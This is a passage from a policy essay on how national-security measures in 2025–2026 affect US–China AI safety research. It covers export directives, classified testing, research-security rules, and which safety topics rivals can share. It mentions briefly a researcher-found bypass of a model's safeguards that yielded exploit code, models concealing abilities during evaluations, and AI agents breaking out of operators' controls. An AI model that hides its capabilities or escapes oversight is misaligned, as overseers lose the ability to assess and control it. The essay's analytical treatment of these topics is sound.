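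The same two researchers also describe how treating AI as a national security issue can make things worse for everyone. States that want a military advantage may put AI into weapons and race to develop it with less caution. In the extreme case, a government might attack a rival's data centres to stop it from completing a system that would give it a decisive advantage. Officials can use the language of national security to support both racing and safety measures, and can pursue both at once. The American plan of 2025, for example, combines a race for dominance with measures on biosecurity.

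Even for biological weapons, there are limits to what one government can do alone. A terrorist who cannot get help from an American model can try a Chinese one, or vice versa. How well safeguards protect people therefore depends on the least careful developer of a capable, widely available system. A government that adopted safeguards only for its own security would eventually have to consider what its rival's developers were doing, and whether it could find out without asking them.

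## How security measures reach AI safety research

To learn how careful a rival's AI developers are, a government needs people who can test models and compare results with foreign colleagues. Most of those people are safety researchers, and security rules can hinder their work. Officials can change a public testing institute's purpose, decide who may use a new model, keep test results secret, or restrict whom researchers may work with. Few of these rules mention safety research, but they affect it because safety researchers depend on the same models, code and colleagues as everyone else in AI.

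### What the public institutes are for

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, during a summit at Bletchley Park on the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Both test models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse. These changes probably affected the technical staff less than the new name suggests. They had tested models for biological and cyber capabilities from the start, and they continued to work on alignment.

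The American renaming changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he also told CAISI to look for back doors and foreign influence in rivals' AI systems and to protect American companies from burdensome rules abroad. That autumn CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. A CAISI researcher may learn a lot about a Chinese model's weaknesses but has no obvious professional reason to tell its developers how to fix them.

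CAISI kept testing American models too. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let it examine their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, and several other leading developers later agreed to do the same.

China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe it as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. It mainly represents China in conversations with other countries' institutes. It does not seem equipped to test models itself, although some of its members test them.

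Its leaders claim government support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, though they could not establish its exact relationship to the state. Its prominent figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and its listed phone number is at Tsinghua. This ambiguity lets Beijing discuss catastrophic risks abroad without imposing new rules on its companies, and lets foreign scientists meet academics instead of officials. But an American university's compliance office has to work out whether the partner is a network of scholars or an arm of the state, and one member, an industrial development centre under the ministry, also does work for the military industry.

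The two official institutes are therefore a poor match. CAISI tests models but has no instructions to help Chinese developers. CnAISDA has good reason to talk but no laboratory of its own, so anyone who wanted a joint test would have to arrange it with CnAISDA's individual members, and the rules on partners would apply to each of them.

### Who may use a frontier model

Researchers can do a lot with open models, whose weights anyone can download. But finding out whether the newest systems are dangerous usually requires access that only the developer can give. In June 2026, the US government took such access away overnight.

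On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had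 confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

A piece of safety research set this off. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a product to defend, so these results deserve some caution. If they are right, this flaw offered China nothing that its own developers lacked.

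The harm to safety work went beyond lost time. Foreign engineers at Anthropic could not lawfully use the model whose safeguards needed attention. Anyone who finds a similar flaw in future will know that reporting it could cause a very large number of people to lose access to a product. That might lead some researchers to report more carefully and others not to report at all.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by the company's account, thought both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government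 earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to reassess if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Reuters' reporting.

OpenAI received milder treatment. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

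Britain's institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but in September it began to lose access as well. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, the first time it had done so with any model. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that no organization outside the United States had the model, though his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* cites a British official who confirmed the request.

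The White House reversed the ban within weeks. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites a report in *The Telegraph* that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately for it. Butcher also attributes the Mythos 5.1 decision to the White House, but Anthropic had not publicly explained it.

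No published rule governed British researchers' access. They had it because the companies agreed to give it, then lost it when the White House asked, and a minister had to negotiate to get it back. Nobody expected American companies to give CnAISDA unreleased models, but a joint US–Chinese evaluation of a frontier model would need permission that even a close ally could not count on.

### Classified tests and an unpublished framework

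Ten days before the Anthropic directive, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure for models with advanced cyber capabilities:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring those capabilities, and set a threshold.
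2. The director of the NSA decides which models cross it and count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may ask whether a model they are working on is covered. They may also give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. Developers and officials choose those partners together.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, is consulted on the design of the scheme, but the order does not name it among the offices the NSA director is to consult when he designates a model. This fits the practice version of securitization, since an intelligence official now makes a decision that a standards body might have made.

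Participation is voluntary and the order rules out a mandatory licence, but commentators disagree about how much choice developers have in practice. Breaking Defense (2026) saw no way to opt out of the NSA's oversight, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Just Security points out that the order cites no statute that would permit compulsory licensing. The order's text better supports Just Security's view, since the NSA can label a model but gains no power to demand one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also raises the possibility of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. After what happened to Anthropic ten days later, though, few developers are likely to do so.

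Researchers outside government who lack a clearance cannot see the questions or the threshold in the NSA's test, so they cannot rerun it or point out mistakes in it. For example, a researcher who has found that models sometimes conceal their abilities during evaluations cannot check whether the NSA's process would detect this. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that even developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify. The order does let officials share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but they are unlikely to share them with a researcher in Beijing.

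Secrecy has some justification here, since developers could train a model to pass a test they had already seen. But the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which does not include a paper that a university group writes with its own money. Legal scholars argue that Congress would have to pass a law before any agency could impose secrecy on private AI research, and that even then the secrecy would be hard to justify under the First Amendment. Classification therefore affects safety researchers mostly when they work with the government. The more testing developers do jointly with officials, as Anthropic promised in June, the more findings officials will be able to classify from the start.

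The voluntary framework is also secret. Officials finished it by their August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. It was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Company lawyers who don't know the answer will usually advise against sharing.

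Some safety work that involves the NSA is still published. On 16 October 2026 the NSA, CISA and NIST, which contributed through CAISI's successor, released ten practices for dealing with AI agents that break out of their operators' controls. The practices include limiting each agent's access, holding drills, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit weak points, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This is useful safety knowledge, and Chinese laboratories can read it as easily as American ones.

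### Whom researchers may work with

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American technology. In March 2025, the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, which had launched a month earlier. Export controls do not cover published research, so Americans can still read the academy's papers and can probably co-write papers with its staff if they intend to publish everything in them. Sharing unpublished code, model weights or the details of a new test may require a licence. Evaluation teams work with such material every day, so the rule probably affects them more than it affects theorists.

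American universities also have research-security duties. A 2022 law bars members of certain foreign talent programmes from federal research grants, and funding agencies require applicants to disclose their foreign posts and support. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has kept out Chinese graduate students and researchers whom officials connect to China's policy of "military-civil fusion". None of these rules forbids a joint paper on alignment, but junior professors who remember the China Initiative may still decide that a Chinese co-author is not worth the risk. In that campaign, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecutors charged academics over undisclosed Chinese ties and then lost or dropped many of the cases.

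The disclosure rules cover positions in Canada as well as China, so they are an ordinary way to manage conflicts of interest. The visa ban targets Chinese nationals and is a security measure by almost any definition.

Cooperation between government scientists has narrowed as well. In December 2024 the United States and China renewed the science and technology agreement they first signed in 1979. The new version runs for five years, covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies. The White House's 2024 list of such technologies includes technologies for improving AI safety under the heading of AI. If officials go by that list, a joint project on AI safety falls outside the agreement. Universities and companies can still cooperate without the agreement, but they lose the political cover it provides.

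Chinese researchers face pressure from their own government too. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. China also widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data that bear on national security, a category with no clear limits. A researcher in Beijing who wants to show a foreign colleague how a Chinese model failed a test has to guess whether the law covers the results.

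Publishers and conferences have sometimes restricted researchers more than any government asked. In May 2019 the IEEE, a large association of engineers, stopped employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers after the US government added Huawei to the Entity List. It dropped the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, published submission rules that would have denied peer review and publication to organizations on a wide range of US sanctions lists. Chinese researchers protested and threatened a boycott. The organizers apologized and narrowed the rule, explaining that they had linked to more lists than the law required them to follow. Both episodes suggest that institutions that fear a penalty will restrict contact on their own initiative.

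### The papers they still write together

American and Chinese researchers have kept working together through the trade war, the China Initiative and the pandemic. China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017.

More recent figures cover AI research in general. Will Knight of *Wired* counted the NeurIPS papers that had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, and found 134 out of 4,497 in 2024 and 141 out of 5,290 in 2025. The number of joint papers rose slightly, but their share fell from about 3.0% to 2.7% because the conference grew faster.

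These figures are less reassuring about safety cooperation than they look. A paper that appears in December may come from a collaboration that began two years earlier, so the effects of new restrictions show up late in the data. Many co-authors also know each other from graduate school, and if fewer Chinese students get visas, fewer such friendships will form. A count of papers also leaves out work that people gave up before writing anything.

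The larger gap in counts of co-authored papers is that they miss most testing of unreleased models, which rarely leads to a joint paper. The measures of 2026 targeted that testing. Co-authors mostly work with published methods and models that anyone can download, and security rules have left that research fairly open. An academic who studies why models deceive people can probably still find a partner in the other country, but it would be much harder for two teams to compare how the latest American and Chinese systems behave before release.

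### How far AI is securitized

In March 2025 the policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, argued that securitization was not inevitable. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. The Chinese Communist Party seemed to treat AI laboratories more like car makers than arms contractors. Private investors were already funding progress, and Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted the government to stay out.

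Leicht also thought that many of those predicting securitization stood to gain from it. Developers could use close ties with the government to shut out newcomers, and safety advocates hoped that Republicans would more readily regulate a strategic asset than a consumer product. He warned that secrecy would weaken outside experts, because officials could reply that the experts knew nothing about the secret capabilities. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to leave safety work to specialists, as Mitrany would have done.

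Another argument from 2025 was that Washington had securitized a technology race, which is much less than a struggle for survival. On this view, security did not yet override every other concern, and officials still disagreed in public about what security required, for example on export controls.

By the summer of 2026, Leicht had concluded in *Locked Down* that securitization was under way and would continue. Opponents of the June executive order had won only a short delay and a shorter review period. One of the officials behind the order was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Small banks had alarmed him about cyberattacks, so the pressure did not come only from people worried about China. Leicht expects officials to repeatedly overreach, retreat after protests and keep part of the new power.

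He changed his mind less than the two titles suggest, because much happened between them. He uses "securitisation" for any shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to national security circles. Under the stricter Copenhagen test, such a shift counts as securitisation only if an audience has accepted exceptional measures in the name of survival.

| Measure | Stated reason | Who went along with it | Break with ordinary rules |
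|---|---|---|---|
| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | National security, with no details | Anthropic complied but objected | Clear |
| Executive Order 14409 | New national security concerns about advanced AI | Federal agencies and participating developers | Partial: secret criteria, no compulsion |
| Request to withhold models from Britain | US authorities should check models first | Apparently both companies | Informal, with no published rule |
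| Research-security rules | Theft and undisclosed foreign influence | Congress, funders and universities | Mostly ordinary law |

The directive comes closest to counting as securitization. It was an exceptional measure by most accounts, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that officials used export control law for something its drafters never intended. But the government did not publicly argue that the country's survival was at stake, or ask a legislature to agree. Anthropic accepted in principle that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process under a statute. Transformer also raises the possibility that the administration simply wanted to hurt a company it disliked. In that case, the episode would be evidence of arbitrary power more than of securitization.

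On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord under which the companies adopt their own safety policies and submit to audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order and quotes Trump's own term for it, "self-policing". The accord suggests that Trump does not think AI threatens the nation's survival, since he would be unlikely to leave control of such a threat to the companies that make it.

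Under the speech-act version of securitization theory, AI as a whole in the United States remains politicized, with frequent attempts to securitize it. Under the practice version, frontier models with strong cyber capabilities are already securitized, even though the speeches are inconsistent, because intelligence officials have taken over decisions about them, officials have sorted users by nationality, and developers have mostly gone along. The evidence from China is thinner because the authorities can warn a researcher against travelling without announcing it. Such practices also suggest securitization, but it is unclear how widely officials apply them.

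The June directive also complicates the test of whether officials would apply the same rule to an ally. It covered British and Chinese users alike, but it was still a security measure because it separated citizens from foreigners. This was arguably worse for a safety researcher in London than a rule aimed at China, since she had no reason to expect it and no way to qualify for an exemption.

Leicht's pattern of overreach and partial retreat fits June well, because the Commerce Department lifted its controls but kept the right to reimpose them. It is too early to know whether the October reversal on British access will follow the same course. Ordinary bargaining worked in both cases, which counts against the idea that security concerns now override everything else. But the bargaining was private, between the government and a single company or ally, and it produced no published rule that another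 laboratory could rely on.

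## Which safety topics can be separated from strategic capability

If Anthropic's tests were right, Chinese developers would have learned nothing from the flaw that led Washington to cut off Fable 5. But a rival could learn a good deal from other safety findings. For example, researchers testing whether a model could break into a power station need to know how power stations fail, and that knowledge would be dangerous in hostile hands even if nobody had ever described AI as a matter of national survival. Officials therefore sometimes have good reason to hesitate over joint safety research, more often on some topics than on others.

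### Four ways that cooperation can go wrong

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sort the topics by risk. They point out that existing rules on research with foreign partners pay little attention to the technology itself. A university will check whether a partner is on a sanctions list, but it has no framework for deciding whether a joint study of watermarks is riskier than a joint study of cyberattacks. They describe four risks:

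1. Research that makes AI safer may also make it more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. A state that would rather be the only one to gain will object to this.
2. The rival may gain more than the state that is ahead, either from the results or from the knowledge and equipment that the partners share along the way.
3. The work may expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure need to know that infrastructure in detail.
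4. A partner may use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The first risk can count against research even when no foreigners are involved, because a state might not want the capability to exist at all. The second matters only between rivals, and it matters most to whichever state thinks it is ahead.

### Human feedback as a capability externality

A capability externality is an improvement in what AI systems can do that is a by-product of safety research. Bucknall and colleagues give the usual example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first round of training, a language model can continue a text but often does not do what a user asks. To fix this, developers show people several answers to the same request and ask which they prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, and then adjust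 the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Safety researchers helped develop the method because they wanted systems to pursue goals that nobody could write down as a formula.

The method also made the systems much more useful. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes it as central to the success of InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) reports that a model trained this way beat its base model on nearly all evaluations. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a study of feedback from specialists, acknowledges that better reward modelling may improve capabilities as well as safety.

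One objection is that RLHF does not really add capabilities. *Generalization Limits* cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. But an army has little use for a model that knows a lot of chemistry and won't answer questions, and the first risk Bucknall and colleagues list includes anything that makes a system more suitable for deployment. I think a practitioner could fairly reply that timing matters more. Every serious developer now knows about RLHF, so an American who explained it to a Chinese colleague today would give nothing away, but explaining it in 2021, before OpenAI published its InstructGPT results, might have given away something valuable.

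Researchers can partly measure how closely safety and capability are linked. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and warns that some safety scores rise with capability. It recommends looking for safety properties that do not. If a property improves as models become more capable, it will probably improve in rival countries even without cooperation, so there may be little need to share some of the riskiest work.

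Alignment methods can also cause harm when they work as intended, because a system that reliably does what its operator wants will do so for an operator who wants to hurt people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that some approaches in principle would not. *Position* (2026) adds that people already use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. A technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb might also stop it from discussing a massacre. Since Chinese leaders worry about models that spread ideas the Party cannot control, an American official could reasonably ask how they would use a better technique.

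*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that every state has a reason to share solutions to alignment, because no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. But the same technique can also help a rival's AI obey its operators, which is a reason not to share it. A government's choice then depends on whether it is more afraid of a rival's AI disobeying its operators or obeying them.

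### How the four areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas in which cooperation has begun or has prominent supporters:

| | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
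| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

None of the ratings is higher than moderate. They are the researchers' judgements about each kind of work, and nobody has checked them against a record of leaks or sabotage.

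Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system or its hardware is true, such as a company's claim that it used no more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. It separates well from strategic capability because inspectors only have to confirm or refute what they have already been told. Knowing how much computing power went into a model does little to help anyone build a better one. The parties can also agree in advance on what to inspect. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

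Most of the remaining risk comes from hardware. Engineers need to know a chip well to build a checking mechanism into it, and an inspector in a data centre will see the security system as well as the processors. A partner might also plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find bugs. They also see an advantage in building the tools jointly, as American and Soviet scientists did for verifying nuclear tests, because each side is more likely to trust a method it helped to make.

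Much of this technology is immature, though. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, cannot yet handle language models. It can also uncover properties that a model's developers did not know about, which would make it riskier to share than a method that only checks known facts. A government that lets its scientists publish methods for counting chips may still refuse to let foreign inspectors use them on its chips.

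Protocols are written procedures, such as criteria for when a model is too dangerous to release or a common definition of an AI incident. They get the lowest rating for every risk because they mostly record what all the parties already know. Nobody has to hand over a model, and negotiators can leave out sensitive subjects. For example, a standard for protecting model weights can describe the protection a developer needs without revealing how any company protects its own.

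But Bucknall and colleagues warn that protocols could become more politicized than the other areas, because they are commitments as well as summaries of research. States and companies have often used technical standards to favour their own industries. The paper gives the example of Chinese actors who promote standards through the International Telecommunication Union and then enforce them on foreign companies in China, though it describes such misuse as the exception. Governments may therefore argue most about the area with the least technical risk, so looking for technical subjects may not be a reliable way to find cooperation.

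Infrastructure ranges from testing software to a jointly owned computing cluster. The software can be harmless. For example, using Inspect, the British institute's testing platform, does not require anyone to reveal national secrets. A cluster is riskier because a partner could use the same processors for a safety experiment and for a harmful system. Sharing does make misuse easier to notice, since a partner has less privacy on a shared machine than on its own.

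Evaluations test what AI systems can do and how safely they behave. Measuring a model does not directly improve it, but researchers often have to draw out its best performance (elicitation), and the same techniques can make the model more useful. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress toward it. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less of this risk, so the risk can vary more between two evaluation projects than between evaluation as a whole and verification.

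### What the ranking leaves out

Bucknall and colleagues rated the risks of cooperation in each area but did not investigate the benefits. They do not claim that their list of risks is complete or that verification and protocols are definitely the best choices. They also did not rate alignment training as a separate area, although RLHF is their example of a capability externality. A government that follows their ranking may therefore still not know whether to share the research that most directly aims to keep AI under control.

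Leaving out the benefits matters, since some work is safe to share mainly because it achieves little. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) approaches the benefits through lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei, Alibaba and Tsinghua University. It cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of "areas of mutual interest", where competitors can cooperate while giving up little. It counts risk evaluations among these areas, along with verification and risk-management standards, and excludes areas of sensitive intellectual property.

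The Singapore contributors compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information although they compete for customers. The comparison is weaker for states, which, unlike aircraft makers, have to worry that a rival will use the information to attack them. But the contributors also suggest that sharing may have become more useful, because several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone misuse biology, and by common benchmarks, models that anyone can download are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Governments therefore have more to gain from good tests for this biological risk than they did in 2025. A leaked test could also do more damage, because more people will soon have a model capable of using it.

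*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Clare, Ibrahim and Richardson, 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found concrete openings for cooperation. Shared concerns in such documents are an encouraging sign that governments may want to cooperate, but they don't establish what a laboratory can safely send abroad. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) addressed that problem for unofficial dialogues, raising the concern that participants might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or unintentionally disclose capabilities.

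Whether a safety topic can be separated from strategic capability also depends on the partner. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) argues that how well a state can tell civilian from military uses depends partly on the other country's political economy. If private firms there answer to the state, or civilian and military industry are closely connected, a foreign government finds it harder to trust that a technology will stay in civilian hands. Kot attributes the shift in American export controls from individual users towards the whole of China partly to this problem. He studied only one case and warns against treating China and the United States as simple opposites, but his argument helps explain why officials might approve a project with a Swiss university and reject the same project with a Chinese one. Chinese officials could apply the same reasoning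 to American developers whose models the NSA has examined.

### A pathogen test and a reporting format

Suppose an American government institute and a Chinese laboratory wanted to test whether a new model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree produce a dangerous virus. They would first have to agree on which steps such a person finds hardest, because a model that helps only with easy steps adds little danger. An attacker could use their list to decide where to concentrate, and each government could learn from it something about what the other's biodefence experts know.

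The two teams would then need questions with correct answers, but a correct answer to a question about making a virus spread more easily is part of the instructions for doing it. They would also want to turn off the model's safeguards, since refusals would hide its capabilities, and to use their best elicitation techniques. One side would therefore be giving the other access to a model that answers questions about pathogens, along with methods for getting better answers from it. The score would also show how useful the model might be to a weapons programme.

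All four risks apply here, and the most serious have little to do with how people talk about AI. The answer key would have been just as sensitive in 1985. The Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention also give American officials reason to ask why a partner wants the answers.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends giving different parties different levels of access, controlling how they share information and delaying publication. Under these arrangements, each country might run its own secret test and send the other only the score. But neither would know whether the other's test was any good, or even whether the two scores measured the same thing.

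A shared reporting format would help readers compare test results from different countries without sending the test material abroad. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose one for company reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. They refined its 28 criteria with comments from 23 experts. Under these criteria, a report should give the number of questions, explain how experts made and checked the answer key, identify the exact model version and list the safeguards that were active. If an American and a Chinese developer both reported a score of 55%, readers could see whether one had tested a model that refused dangerous requests and the other had not.

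Under the format, developers also explain what a score would mean. In one of the paper's examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would be weaker evidence that the model has the skill and would require further tests.

Another example shows how to report on dangerous material by blacking out the pathogen's name in a question about modifying it and omitting about 600 words of laboratory procedure from the answer. Readers can still judge how detailed the answer had to be, and they learn that the question was close to average difficulty for the test. Developers may leave out hazardous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, which then vouches for them in the report.

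Agreeing on this format would create little risk of any of the four kinds. The format includes a description of elicitation techniques, which could be useful to a rival, but developers can withhold sensitive parts. Agreeing on a format is also much less ambitious than joint testing, which could show that a particular model is dangerous before its release. A common format only makes published results easier to interpret. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, a report can meet the standard even if the test it describes is badly flawed.

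Trust would be harder to establish between rivals than between a company and its own government. A Chinese reader has little reason to believe an American institute that vouches for the redacted parts of a report, and vice versa. Verification research might eventually let each side confirm a result without seeing the test questions, but Bucknall and colleagues cited only early proofs of concept for testing environments that keep the data private.

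### Why technical work can still be securitized

Research on cyber security gives a reason to doubt the functionalist expectation that political conflict over reporting formats and verification would fade if governments handed them to specialists. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) examines technification, the presentation of an issue as one for experts alone. It treats technification as an action, much as Wæver treats calling something a security problem. Someone who describes an issue as technical gives experts authority over it and implies that everyone already agrees on the aim.

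Technification and securitization can support each other. Computer scientists had long treated security as a matter of writing good programs and keeping intruders out. In 1991 an American scientific board also warned that terrorists might soon do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. Few people outside the field could judge such claims, and military or commercial secrecy hid much of the evidence. The experts therefore gained authority to speak about disasters that had not yet happened, and politicians could cite these experts as neutral. Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that a securitizing move on its own draws public attention, which gives critics something to challenge, while technical language can hide the political choices behind the move.

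The main case is Estonia in 2007. The government had moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, which angered many ethnic Russians. Attackers then flooded the websites of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks with traffic until they stopped working. Estonian officials spoke of terrorism and a national security situation, and press reports featured many experts explaining how the attackers had used infected computers around the world. Computer specialists took over defending the systems and tracing the attackers. The grievances of Russian-speaking Estonians, the political part of the story, largely dropped out of international coverage. The securitization was only partly successful, because NATO would not treat the attacks as military action, but it did support a cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

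The NSA's classified procedure for "covered frontier models" shares some of these features, because a security agency bases its decision on technical measurements that outsiders cannot dispute.

Technification, the treatment of a security issue as a matter for experts, weakens the link Mitrany made between technical and non-political work. Hansen and Nissenbaum redefine non-politicized issues as those that attract little political or media attention and that people regulate through consensual, technical measures. The kind of agency Mitrany wanted would fit close to this category on the Copenhagen School's scale from non-politicized to securitized. But a security programme run by experts can look much the same from outside. The difference is whether people who disagree can find out what the experts have assumed and try to change it. Hansen and Nissenbaum therefore distinguish technification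 from "proper" desecuritization, which reopens an issue to political debate.

The pathogen test raises the question of how much additional risk of an attack is acceptable in return for faster work on vaccines. Experts cannot settle this, just as they cannot settle whether a dam's power is worth the farms it would flood. The ratings for cooperation raise the same kind of question. Experts may agree that sharing a tool carries a moderate risk of exposing secrets, but two governments that accept that estimate can still disagree about whether to take the risk.

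Hansen and Nissenbaum studied how governments present threats, not how rivals work together, so their findings do not show that technical cooperation will fail. A little technification might even help cooperation begin, because an official may approve a dull-looking project on reporting formats that she would not want to defend in public. But because nobody would have made the political case for the project, it would be vulnerable as soon as a legislator asked what the specialists had been sharing.

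## Technical talks between rivals held as security policy

A dull project may survive because few people notice it, but rivals have also exchanged technical knowledge with the full attention of their security officials. In 1962 the American government let the Soviet Union know how it locked its nuclear weapons, and in 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions. American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI, with long gaps, since 2024. The nuclear cases are the best evidence against the claim that securitization blocks technical cooperation, because neither country had to take nuclear weapons out of the security domain first.

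### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps anyone without the code from arming it. American engineers developed the first ones around 1960, when the United States kept many weapons at allied bases in Europe. Visiting members of Congress had found bombs loaded on allied aircraft and guarded by little more than a single American sentry. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

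That December the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Officials hoped the Soviet Union would take note. A Soviet officer who fired without orders could start a war as easily as an American one, so the United States would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too.

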